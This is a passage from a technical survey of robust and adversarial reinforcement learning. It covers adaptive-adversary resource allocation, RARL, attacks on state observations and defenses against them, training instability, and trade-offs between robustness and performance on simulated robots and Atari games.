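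Other sets can be more demanding. For sets based on the *chi-square divergence*, which averages the squared relative changes in probability, *ORVIT* (2025) gives a bound that grows in proportion to $1+\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is now the radius of the set. The method learns by acting in the environment, without a simulator. The paper also cites an earlier bound for learning from past records with KL sets. For a problem of $H$ steps, that bound contains the factor $e^H$, which is about 22,000 for 10 steps and 485 million for 20. Both bounds are upper limits on what particular methods need, so better methods may need far less.

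*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the best achievable rates for maximizing long-run average reward without discounting. Its results require a simulator and rectangular sets, and it leaves coupled sets and learning by exploration open.

All these results assume the size of the set is given, but as in the guard example, past data can't determine that size when the opponent adapts.

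### Selling limited stock to an adversary

A firm with limited stock faces a sequence of decisions in which each sale changes what it can offer later. The remaining stock may also affect which customers come next, since customers react to empty shelves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, model this as a zero-sum game. The firm first commits to a policy. In each period, the adversary sees the remaining stock and picks the next type of request from a permitted list, aiming to minimize the firm's total expected revenue. The firm then sees the request and decides how to serve it.

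Because the firm sees each request before responding, the minimization comes first in the Bellman equation:

$$V_t(x) = \min_{b} \; \max_{a} \; \Big\{ \text{revenue}_t(x,a,b) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x')\big] \Big\}$$

Here $t$ is the period, $x$ the remaining stock, $b$ the request, $a$ the firm's response and $x'$ the stock left for the next period. The game is a rectangular robust MDP, but writing it in the usual form would require the firm to choose a plan for every possible request. With ten products and six customer types, there are about $10^{18}$ such plans for a single level of stock. The equation above instead finds the best response to one type at a time.

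Earlier work on this problem mostly assumed an oblivious adversary. Researchers compared a policy's earnings with what a firm that knew the sequence of requests beforehand could have earned, and judged the policy by its *competitive ratio*, the lowest value of that share over all fixed sequences. Wang and colleagues show that this measure fails when the adversary adapts.

In one example, a firm has one unit to sell, and the first customer offers 0.01. If the firm sells, the next customer offers 1, and if it doesn't, the next customer offers nothing. Selling earns 0.01, but in hindsight the firm appears to have missed a sale at 1. It could never have made that sale, because the offer of 1 comes only after the unit is sold. Policy regret corrects the same error in repeated games. Wang and colleagues instead evaluate a policy by the revenue it can guarantee.

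Large problems have too many levels of stock to solve exactly, so the researchers train both sides in simulation. Each round of training has three steps:

1. A *critic*, a function that estimates future revenue from any situation, learns from simulated sales under the current policies. It then stays fixed for the rest of the round.
2. The adversary updates its policy several times, shifting probability toward requests that the critic rates as bad for the firm.
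3. The firm updates its policy once, shifting probability toward responses that the critic rates as good.

Training of this kind can cycle, with each side repeatedly adjusting to the other and neither settling. To reduce the cycling, both sides get a small bonus for keeping their choices random. Wang and colleagues prove that when tables store the policies, the current pair of policies approaches the equilibrium of the game with these bonuses at a steady rate, until only the error from imperfect estimates remains. For large problems, neural networks replace the tables.

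The experiments cover two tasks. In the assortment task, a shop decides which products to show each customer. The standard rule for comparison is *inventory balancing*, which lowers a product's weight in the decision as its stock runs down. In the capacity task, a firm accepts or rejects orders that use shared resources. The standard rule there is *dual mirror descent*, which puts an internal price on each resource and adjusts it after every order.

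The small versions have two products or resources and at most nine periods, so the researchers could compute the exact worst case for every policy. The large versions have ten products or resources and ten periods. For these, they held each policy fixed, including the standard rules, trained five new adversaries against it, and averaged the revenue.

| Revenue against an adversary | Best possible | Learned, tables | Learned, networks | Standard rule |
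|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small assortment | 41.25 | 41.21 (99.9%) | 40.22 (97.5%) | 38.57 (93.5%) |
| Small capacity | 20.00 | 19.99 (99.9%) | 19.79 (99.0%) | 15.00 (75.0%) |
| Large assortment | – | – | 6.43 | 6.22 |
| Large capacity | – | – | 205.3 | 121.0 |

On the large versions, the learned policies earned 3.39% more than inventory balancing and 71.25% more than dual mirror descent. These figures are less certain than those for the small versions, because a trained adversary may miss the most damaging strategy and because averaging revenue over five adversaries gives a higher result than taking the worst of the five would.

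The adversaries won by getting the firm to use up its most flexible resources early. In the small assortment task, inventory balancing shows only the scarce, expensive product in the first two periods. The adversary sends customers who prefer the cheap product, and they either buy the scarce one or leave. Later it sends customers who strongly prefer the expensive product. The learned policy shows the cheap product from the start and has 21% of the scarce stock left by period 6, compared with 7% under inventory balancing. In the large capacity task, the learned policy gives up about 30 in revenue over the first three periods and gains more than 110 over the rest.

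### What happens under ordinary demand

Inventory balancing has a guaranteed competitive ratio against any fixed sequence of requests, and dual mirror descent is designed to do well on both random and hostile sequences, so neither standard rule is an expected-value policy. The gains therefore show the benefit of planning for an adversary that adapts, compared with using rules that mostly guard against one that doesn't. A policy tuned to a demand forecast might have done worse than either rule under attack, but the experiments did not include one.

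For demand that doesn't react to the firm's stock, Wang and colleagues report the lowest share of the hindsight revenue that each policy earned on any sequence they tested. They tested every possible sequence for the policies stored in tables and 10,000 random sequences for the networks.

| Lowest share of hindsight revenue | Learned | Standard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small assortment, tables | 0.884 | 0.855 |
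| Small assortment, networks | 0.946 | 0.855 |
| Small capacity, tables | 0.620 | 0.588 |
| Small capacity, networks | 0.669 | 0.594 |
| Large assortment, networks | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Large capacity, networks | 0.405 | 0.447 |

The learned policies did better in five of the six comparisons, though the large assortment result is nearly a tie. In the large capacity task, where they gained most under attack, their lowest share was about 9% below that of dual mirror descent. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness reduces performance only slightly when demand doesn't react.

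The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the lowest share over thousands of sequences is itself a worst-case measure. A policy can score well on it while earning less on a typical day. Calculating the price of robustness or the break-even frequency for these policies would require their average revenues under ordinary demand. A firm with a good forecast could try a less cautious version that Wang and colleagues describe, in which the adversary incurs a KL penalty for departing from the forecast.

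## How are reinforcement-learning agents trained against an adversary?

Value iteration works through a list of states, which is easy for a factory with only two. The state of a simulated two-legged walker is 17 numbers for its joint angles and speeds. Each number can take any value in a range, so no list could hold every state. *Deep reinforcement learning* replaces the list with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over actions.

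Most of the methods below train that network by *policy gradient*. The agent runs its current policy $\pi_\theta$ for $N$ episodes. For each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the algorithm estimates the *advantage* $A_t$, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy earns on average from that state. It then changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{episodes}}\;\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

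Policy-gradient training makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely. A large step based on one batch of episodes can ruin a policy, so the standard algorithms TRPO and PPO limit how much each update changes it. Because the training needs only sample episodes, not the transition probabilities, it can also train an adversary, with the sign of the reward reversed.

### What the adversary controls

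In a survey, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for attacks: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. Four kinds of adversary matter most for a trained agent:

| The adversary controls | Example | Effect on the true state |
|---|---|---|
| Forces on the body | A push on a walking robot's foot | Changes it directly |
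| The agent's actions | A motor that turns further than commanded | Changes it through the distorted action |
| The agent's observations | A position reading that is a few meters off | None, until the agent acts on the reading |
| A rival player | A car that blocks the lane | Changes it through the rival's own moves |

Adversaries that apply forces, distort actions or act as rival players all change what happens next, so they fit the robust Bellman equation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024), for example, uses a max-min equation of this kind for distorted actions. Adversaries that give the agent false observations need a different model.

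### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought ideas from H-infinity control into reinforcement learning in 2005. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) turned these ideas into a training method for neural networks. They were concerned more with the gap between simulators and reality than with attackers. Unexpected friction acts on a robot like an extra force, so they reasoned that an agent trained to withstand forces chosen to disrupt it should also cope with friction.

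RARL trains two networks in alternation:

1. Both networks start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's network stays fixed while the agent practices against it and updates its policy several times to raise its reward.
3. The agent's network stays fixed while the adversary updates its policy several times to lower the same reward.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, 500 times on most of the original tasks.

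In experiments with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), the adversary pushed on chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a walker. The maximum force corresponds to the uncertainty set in robust optimization. RARL is ordinary training if that maximum is zero, and the agent can't do the task at all if it is too high.

The adversaries learned sensible attacks. When a cart balancing a pole stood still with the pole tilted, the adversary pushed the pole further over, like the worst-case disturbance in H-infinity control. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole upright.

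Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents per task with RARL and 50 with ordinary TRPO. With no adversary present, the best RARL agents scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah task and 5,854 on the walker task, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for the best TRPO agents. The two methods scored within about 1% of each other on the other three tasks. RARL agents also did better when the researchers changed the robots' mass or friction, and when they trained a new adversary against each finished agent. That adversary was similar to the ones the RARL agents had trained against, so the last test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

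### When the adversary falsifies observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. This is an ordinary MDP with an added set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$. The adversary picks a false state $\hat s$ from $B(s)$, and the agent acts as if $\hat s$ were true, but the next state depends on $s$ and the agent's action. In the experiments, $B(s)$ contains every state whose coordinates are each within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding coordinates of $s$.

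For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

This equation evaluates a policy but doesn't find the best one. In a robust MDP, the planner can choose the best action in each state separately, but here the policy has to respond to an observation the same way whatever the true state is.

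Suppose a robot reaches one of two junctions. Turning left earns 1 at the first, turning right earns 1 at the second, and a wrong turn earns nothing. The adversary can make either junction look like the other, so a robot that trusts its camera always turns the wrong way and earns 0. No policy is best at both junctions against this adversary. Always turning left earns 1 at the first and 0 at the second, always turning right does the opposite, and tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average at both.

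Zhang and colleagues prove that the best policies may need to randomize, and that there may be no policy that is best from every state. Their proof covers policies that use only the current observation, and memory can help. In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world where an adversary could shift the agent's apparent position by one square. These shifts repeatedly led an otherwise perfect policy into a trap. A policy with eight internal memory states earned almost the full reward against the same adversary.

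### Penalizing sensitivity

The most obvious defense is to show the agent false observations during training, but this often failed in the 2020 experiments. When the adversary attacked half of the hopper's training steps, the trained agent earned a reward of 174 even without an attack, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues instead added a *smoothness penalty*, based on a bound on the damage an attack can do:

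$$V_{\text{no attack}} - V_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

The *total variation distance* $D_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If false observations barely change what the agent does, they can't do much harm. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant $\alpha$ to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 20,000, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if attacks shift the action probabilities by less than half a percentage point, so it motivates the penalty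 but rarely gives a useful guarantee.

For each state the agent visits, the algorithm searches for the false observation that changes the agent's action most, and adds the size of that change to the training loss. The search can use noisy gradient steps, which may miss the worst observation. Alternatively, a *convex relaxation* bounds the network's output for every observation in $B(s)$, though the bounds may be looser than necessary. The penalty requires extra computation but no extra episodes.

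The smoothness penalty treats changes of the same size alike, whether or not they matter for the task, so a smooth policy can still perform badly under attack. On the hopper task, training with a learned attacker gave more reward under attack than the penalty did at any weight, and the largest weight made the agent perform much worse even without an attack.

Designers usually choose the weight by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a minimum for worst-case performance. The weight increases when the policy performs below that minimum and decreases when the policy meets it.

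### Training with a learned attacker

Once the policy is fixed, finding the best attack means solving an ordinary MDP. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2021 to train attackers with PPO. The attacker needs to run the agent but doesn't need access to the inside of its network. A four-legged robot called Ant earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, which means the robot hardly moved. The learned attack reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backward.

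*Alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA) trains this attacker and the agent in turns, as RARL does. The agent has a harder problem than in RARL because it can't see the true state, even when the attacker is fixed. The researchers therefore gave some agents an *LSTM*, a network with memory. The attacker needs its own episodes, so a round with one update for each side takes about twice as many episodes as one update in ordinary training.

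ATLA worked poorly on Ant, a task whose state has 111 numbers. Under the strongest attack found, ATLA agents earned a reward of 33 without memory and 716 with it, while agents trained with the smoothness penalty earned 2,511. Combining ATLA, memory and the penalty raised this to 3,765. Zhang and colleagues explain that the methods fix different problems, since the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small input changes and the attacker exposes mistakes in the policy itself.

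### Estimating the worst case directly

A third approach, WocaR-RL, skips the attacker. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) trains an extra critic to estimate the reward the agent would earn under the worst possible attack:

$$Q_{wc}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}(s')} Q_{wc}(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{A}}(s')$ is the set of actions that a false observation in state $s'$ might cause the agent to take. The algorithm finds this set by convex relaxation. Training then favors actions with a high $Q_{wc}$ as well as a high ordinary value. The critic learns from episodes the agent has already collected, and the paper reports that the method needs half as many episodes and half as much computation as methods that train an attacker.

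The relaxation can include actions that no attack could cause. With an exact critic, $Q_{wc}$ would then be a lower bound on the true worst case, and a loose relaxation would make the agent guard against impossible attacks. The method also assumes that the adversary makes small changes across the whole observation, so it doesn't cover attacks such as a conspicuous patch on one part of a camera image.

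WocaR-RL also works better when combined with the smoothness penalty. Andam and colleagues explain why by bounding the damage from attacks in terms of both the WocaR-RL objective and the penalty.

### Why alternating training can cycle or diverge

The guard with two sites shows how training in turns can go wrong. Let $p$ be the guard's probability of standing at the large site and $a$ the attacker's probability of hitting it. The guard's expected loss and its slopes are

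$$L = 10(1-p)a + 6p(1-a), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = 6 - 16a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 10 - 16p$$

The guard moves $p$ to lower $L$, and the attacker moves $a$ to raise it. Both slopes are zero at the saddle point, where $p = 0.625$ and $a = 0.375$. Each side's slope depends only on the other side's choice, so the updates don't steer the pair toward that point. When $a$ is above 0.375, the guard shifts toward the large site. Once $p$ passes 0.625, the attacker shifts toward the small site, and the guard follows when $a$ falls below 0.375.

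If the two sides take turns making small steps, they circle the saddle point forever. If they step at the same time with a step size of 0.01, their distance from the saddle point grows by about 1.3% per step, doubling every 55 steps, until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. Over a full circle, $p$ averages about 0.625, but RARL keeps only the last policy.

The bonus for random choices that Wang and colleagues used encourages the agent and the adversary to choose among their actions with more even probabilities, and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) applies the idea to robots. Neural networks add a further difficulty because the average reward is such an irregular function of their parameters that a saddle point is hard to find and may not exist.

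Training also fails when one side learns much faster than the other. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that when a system is hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. The agent then spends its training falling over and can end up less robust than before. Conversely, according to *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, zero-sum training doesn't guarantee that the adversary keeps improving, and an agent can overfit to a weak one.

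### What researchers have proved for linear systems

Theorists can say when this training works mainly for linear systems with quadratic costs. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found two ways RARL can destabilize even a system with a single state variable. They used exact gradients, so noisy data did not cause the instability.

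Both failures also occur in the scalar plant from the discussion of H-infinity control, $dx/dt = x + u + w$. The agent sets $u = -kx$ to minimize the total of $x^2 + u^2 - \gamma^2 w^2$ over time, and the adversary sets $w = \ell x$ to maximize it, with $\gamma = 1.2$. The plant is stable when $k$ exceeds $1 + \ell$.

Suppose training starts from the average-optimal gain, $k = 2.414$, which keeps the plant stable when there is no adversary. As the adversary trains, it raises $\ell$ toward 1.414, where the plant becomes unstable and the cost grows without limit. The penalty on the adversary's effort is too small to prevent this, because this controller's worst-case amplification is 1.85, well above $\gamma$.

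If the agent starts from a gain of $k = 10$, where the amplification is only 1.12, the adversary's best response is $\ell = 5.70$ and the plant stays stable. But if the agent then trains against this fixed adversary, every reduction in $k$ lowers its cost. Below about $k = 6.77$, the penalty on the adversary's effort outweighs the agent's own costs, so the agent benefits when the state grows. It keeps lowering $k$ until the plant becomes unstable at $k = 6.70$.

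Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to start training from a controller whose worst-case amplification is already below $\gamma$, which here means a gain above 6.39, and to train the adversary until it converges after every small step by the agent. They prove that the controller's worst-case amplification then stays below $\gamma$ and that the controller approaches the saddle point, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ steps. If no suitable starting controller is available, they first adjust another controller to reduce its amplification directly. In their simulations, simpler alternating updates usually, but not always, worked from a suitable starting controller.

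Other work extends these results to learning from data. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* proves convergence for methods that estimate gradients from sample runs. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies methods with a critic, using the equivalence between worst-case and risk-sensitive control. But the analysis by Zhang, Hu and Başar relies on the fact that, in linear-quadratic games, any point where both gradients are zero is a saddle point. This doesn't generally hold for neural networks controlling a walking robot.

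### Letting the agent anticipate the adversary

RARL's updates treat the adversary as fixed while the agent learns. In practice the agent commits to a policy first and the adversary responds, as in a *Stackelberg* or leader-follower game. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, build this order into the gradient. If $f$ is the agent's average reward, $\theta$ its parameters and $\psi^*(\theta)$ the adversary's best response, the agent follows

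$$\frac{df}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second accounts for how the adversary will react to the change in policy.

In the earlier guard example, the attackers adapted only partly, so the share of attacks on the large site was $0.7 - 0.6p$. If the guard takes small steps using only the first term, $p$ settles at 0.54, for an average loss of 3.75. Adding the second term moves $p$ to the best value, 0.58, and lowers the loss to 3.73.

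The derivative $d\psi^*/d\theta$ is hard to compute because it requires second derivatives of the adversary's objective. For a network with only 5,000 parameters, these form a matrix with 25 million entries, which the algorithm must also invert. Adding a constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry makes the inversion stable. *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (2021) proves that the update approaches the full leader-follower gradient as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the ordinary gradient as $\lambda$ grows. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), the attacker instead finds its perturbation in $K$ steps, and the agent's gradient accounts for how those steps depend on the agent's policy.

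Huang and colleagues also changed the adversary's goal, because a zero-sum adversary may make the task impossible. In their highway simulation, a zero-sum adversary learned within about 20 rounds to block the main lane before the agent's car could merge, and the agent learned only to drive to the end of the ramp. They then trained a third agent to do as well as possible against the current adversary, and rewarded the adversary for the difference between that agent's score and the main agent's. This difference is the regret in minimax regret. The adversary gets no reward for blocking the road, because neither agent can do well on a blocked road. With this change, the main agent learned to cross quickly to the far lane.

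To test the gradient separately, the researchers kept this goal and compared update rules on a simulated moon lander with delayed controls. Training was steadier with the leader-follower gradient than with two ordinary rules, but the comparison covered only five runs of a small task.

### RACER

RACER, published in September 2026, also discourages the adversary from making the task hopeless. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, give the adversary the reward

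$$r_{\text{adversary}} = -\big(r_{\text{agent}} + R(s)\big)$$

where $R(s)$ is a risk score that rises when, for example, a walking robot's torso drops too low. The adversary loses reward whenever the robot is close to falling, so it learns to ease off there and push harder when the robot is steady. When the researchers reversed the sign of the risk term, so that the adversary pushed hardest on a falling robot, training became much less stable.

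RACER's second change is a small penalty on the squared difference between its two critics' estimates. RACER builds on *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid optimism. Under attack, their estimates can differ widely, and always using the lower one then makes the agent too pessimistic.

In their hardest test, Wu and colleagues froze each trained agent and continued training an adversary against it. They compared RACER with RARL and three later variants. MixedNE-LD adds noise to the updates, CAT strengthens the adversary on a fixed schedule, and QARL, the method RACER extends, gradually makes the adversary more rational. The table gives the average reward and standard deviation over five runs.

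| Method | Walker, running | Hopper, standing | Cheetah, running | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on the walker (by 16%), the hopper (by 24%) and the cheetah (by 6%), and ties with QARL for the highest on the cart and pole. With only five runs and such large spreads, all of these differences could be due to chance. The penalty on the critics' disagreement had an erratic effect in a separate test with changed masses and friction. Weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 did better than no penalty on all four tasks, but the weight between them, 0.001, did worse on all four.

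Wu and colleagues also report scores for SAC, the ordinary agent, only without an adversary (261, 119, 275 and 498.5). RACER under attack beat the first three scores and matched the fourth. Either RACER learned these tasks better in the first place or the adversaries did little damage. Without attacking the SAC agents too, the experiment can't show how much of RACER's score comes from training against an adversary.

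## Do adversarially trained agents do better under attack, and what do they lose otherwise?

Adversarial training is worthwhile if agents gain more reward under attack than they lose the rest of the time. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured both the gain and the loss on simulated walking robots whose observations an attacker could falsify. They trained some agents with ordinary PPO and others with an adversarial version. For every step the robot had taken, the adversarial version searched for the false observation that made good actions least likely and bad ones most likely. The network then learned to act well on those false observations instead of the true ones.

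Li and colleagues trained each kind of agent 17 times per robot and reported the median agent. The table shows its average reward per episode, first without an attack and then under whichever of six attacks lowered it most. The last column shows the result of the break-even formula for these figures.

| Robot | No attack: ordinary | No attack: adversarial | Worst attack: ordinary | Worst attack: adversarial | Break-even frequency |
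|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 | 52% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 | 73% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 | 74% |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 | 44% |

Adversarial training increased reward under the worst attack on all four robots, but reduced reward without an attack by 32% to 72%. On Hopper, it lost 980 reward without an attack and gained 922 under attack, so attacks would have to occur in about 52% of episodes before it had the better average. This threshold is much higher than the 11% for the guard with two sites or the 27% or less that Shan and Zhuang found for security grants.

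The thresholds are rough because each rests on one agent per method and rewards varied a lot between episodes (the adversarial Walker2d agent's rewards had a standard deviation of 983 even without an attack). Li and colleagues also ran the two most compute-intensive attacks only on the median agents, which they had chosen using the other four attacks.

On a fifth and harder robot, Humanoid, the adversarially trained agent did worse both with and without attacks. Without an attack, it earned 551, while the ordinary agent earned 5,227. The ordinary agent also scored higher under all four attacks the researchers tried, by 910 to 522 in the closest case. They did not report results on this robot for the two attacks that need the most computation, so a stronger attacker might still reverse the order.

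Li and colleagues also measure robustness as the share of its normal reward that an agent loses under attack. A policy that ignored its observations would lose nothing by this measure. The adversarial Humanoid agent loses only about 5%, because its normal reward is already so low.

### How good the attacker has to be

The six attacks differ in how they choose the false observation. *Random* adds noise. *Critic* uses an estimate of future reward to look for an observation that leads to a bad action. *MAD* looks for the observation that changes the agent's action most. The other three first learn about the particular agent. *RS* trains an estimate of how much reward each action leads to. *SA-RL* is the trained attacker that made Ant walk backward in Zhang and colleagues' work. *PA-AD* trains a network to pick a harmful action and then searches for an observation that causes it.

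Each entry gives the ordinary agent's reward, then the adversarial agent's.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,923 / 2,058 | 4,628 / 1,815 | 4,463 / 1,363 | 5,329 / 2,026 |
| Critic | 2,035 / 3,156 | 4,584 / 2,360 | 3,281 / 1,359 | 4,696 / 1,976 |
| MAD | 1,763 / 2,225 | 4,507 / 1,944 | 918 / 1,402 | 1,768 / 1,839 |
| RS | 756 / 1,001 | 1,062 / 1,360 | 1,049 / 1,230 | 1,097 / 1,661 |
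| SA-RL | 79 / 1,032 | 719 / 1,270 | −213 / 1,079 | −1,398 / 1,648 |
| PA-AD | 823 / 1,799 | 336 / 1,460 | −69 / 1,216 | −3,107 / 1,675 |

Random noise reduces the ordinary agents' reward by at most 12%, and they still earn far more than the adversarially trained agents. They also earn more on three of the four robots under the critic attack. The adversarially trained agents earn more on all four robots only under the three learning-based attacks.

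So the break-even frequency depends on the attacker's skill. If RS were the strongest attack possible, adversarial training would break even only when attacks came in 80% to 95% of episodes, depending on the robot. An owner who expects either faulty sensors or an attacker who can't practice against the agent would do better with ordinary training in most of these cases.

### A case where the loss is unavoidable

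It is unclear whether robustness requires losing this much performance or whether a better training method could reduce the loss. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which any robust classifier provably loses some accuracy, however much data it is trained on.

The task is to guess a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

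An attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ moves the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the classifier that averages them is wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature's two values are 2 apart, so a shift of 0.06 can't turn one into the other, and a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can achieve the highest possible accuracy both on ordinary data and under attack. Under this attack, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones 95% of the time, and the classifier is right in those cases only if it follows the strong one. In ordinary data the two disagree only 5% of the time, but following the strong feature is then a mistake. Each percentage point of ordinary error can therefore allow at most $95/5 = 19$ points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can't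 exceed 19% under attack, and one with 96% can't exceed 76%.

The loss here is unavoidable but small. The robust classifier loses about 5 points of accuracy without an attack and gains about 95 under attack, so its overall accuracy matches the standard classifier's when attackers alter about 5% of the inputs. The theorem shows that a trade-off can exist, but it gives no reason to expect one as large as on the walking robots.

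Reinforcement learning has its own examples, such as the two junctions that an attacker can make look alike. Trusting the camera is the best policy there without an attack, but tossing a coin is better under one. This conflict arises because the robot has to act differently at the two junctions but can't tell them apart under attack. People sometimes trace it to a slightly different problem, described in the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, that there may be no policy that is best from every state under attack. But the conflict remains even if we fix how often the robot starts at each junction, which lets us rank the policies by their average.

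### When both goals share a best policy

The conflict disappears if a false observation can never change which action is best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that, under this assumption, the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy against the strongest attacker. A policy that takes the best action for the state it sees also takes the best action for the true state, so the attacker can't lower its reward. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the analysis to policy-based methods such as PPO.

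This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the assumption rules out both the confusable junctions and the weak features. Its usefulness depends on how often it holds in real tasks, and the 2024 paper argues that exceptions are very rare in complex ones. But the assumption can't hold everywhere if the state changes gradually and different states call for different actions. A robot that corrects left and right leans differently must switch corrections at some angle, and near that angle a small error changes the best action.

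Such errors may not matter much, since two actions are nearly equally good at the point where one overtakes the other. Suppose the long-run value of every action changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the state. An observation that is off by $\epsilon$ can then make the agent choose an action that is worse by at most $2L\epsilon$. Over a whole run with discount factor $\gamma$, the loss is at most

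$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This is small when values change smoothly. It can be large for a walking robot, where a slight difference in posture may determine whether it recovers or falls over.

According to the 2024 paper, ordinary training produces fragile agents, even when a policy can be both good and robust, because it keeps the *average* error in the agent's value estimates low. This leaves room for large errors in tiny pockets of the state space. Suppose these pockets fill only a thousandth of the space, but an attacker can reach one from every state. Random noise would land in one about once in a thousand steps, while an attacker who searches could use one at every step. This fits the results on the walking robots, where ordinary agents tolerate noise but fail badly under a learned attack.

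The remedy is to train on the *largest* error near each state. In practice, the method weights each example in a batch by an exponential function of its worst nearby error. These weights have the same form as the worst distribution in a KL ambiguity set. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 on four Atari games, with an attacker who could change each pixel by one brightness level out of 255. Each entry gives the score without an attack, then the score under a gradient-based attack.

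| Game | Trained on average error | Trained on largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 / 27 | 1,356 / 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

Robust training lowered scores without attacks only on Freeway, where the robust agent would still score higher on average if at least 2% of games were attacked. The tests did not include trained attackers, but a separate calculation guaranteed that no permitted change could alter the agent's action in 95% to 98% of the frames it encountered, which limits what any attacker could do.

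On RoadRunner, training only on the worst example in each batch gave a score of 25,160 without an attack, lower than with equal weights (40,890) or exponential weights (49,500).

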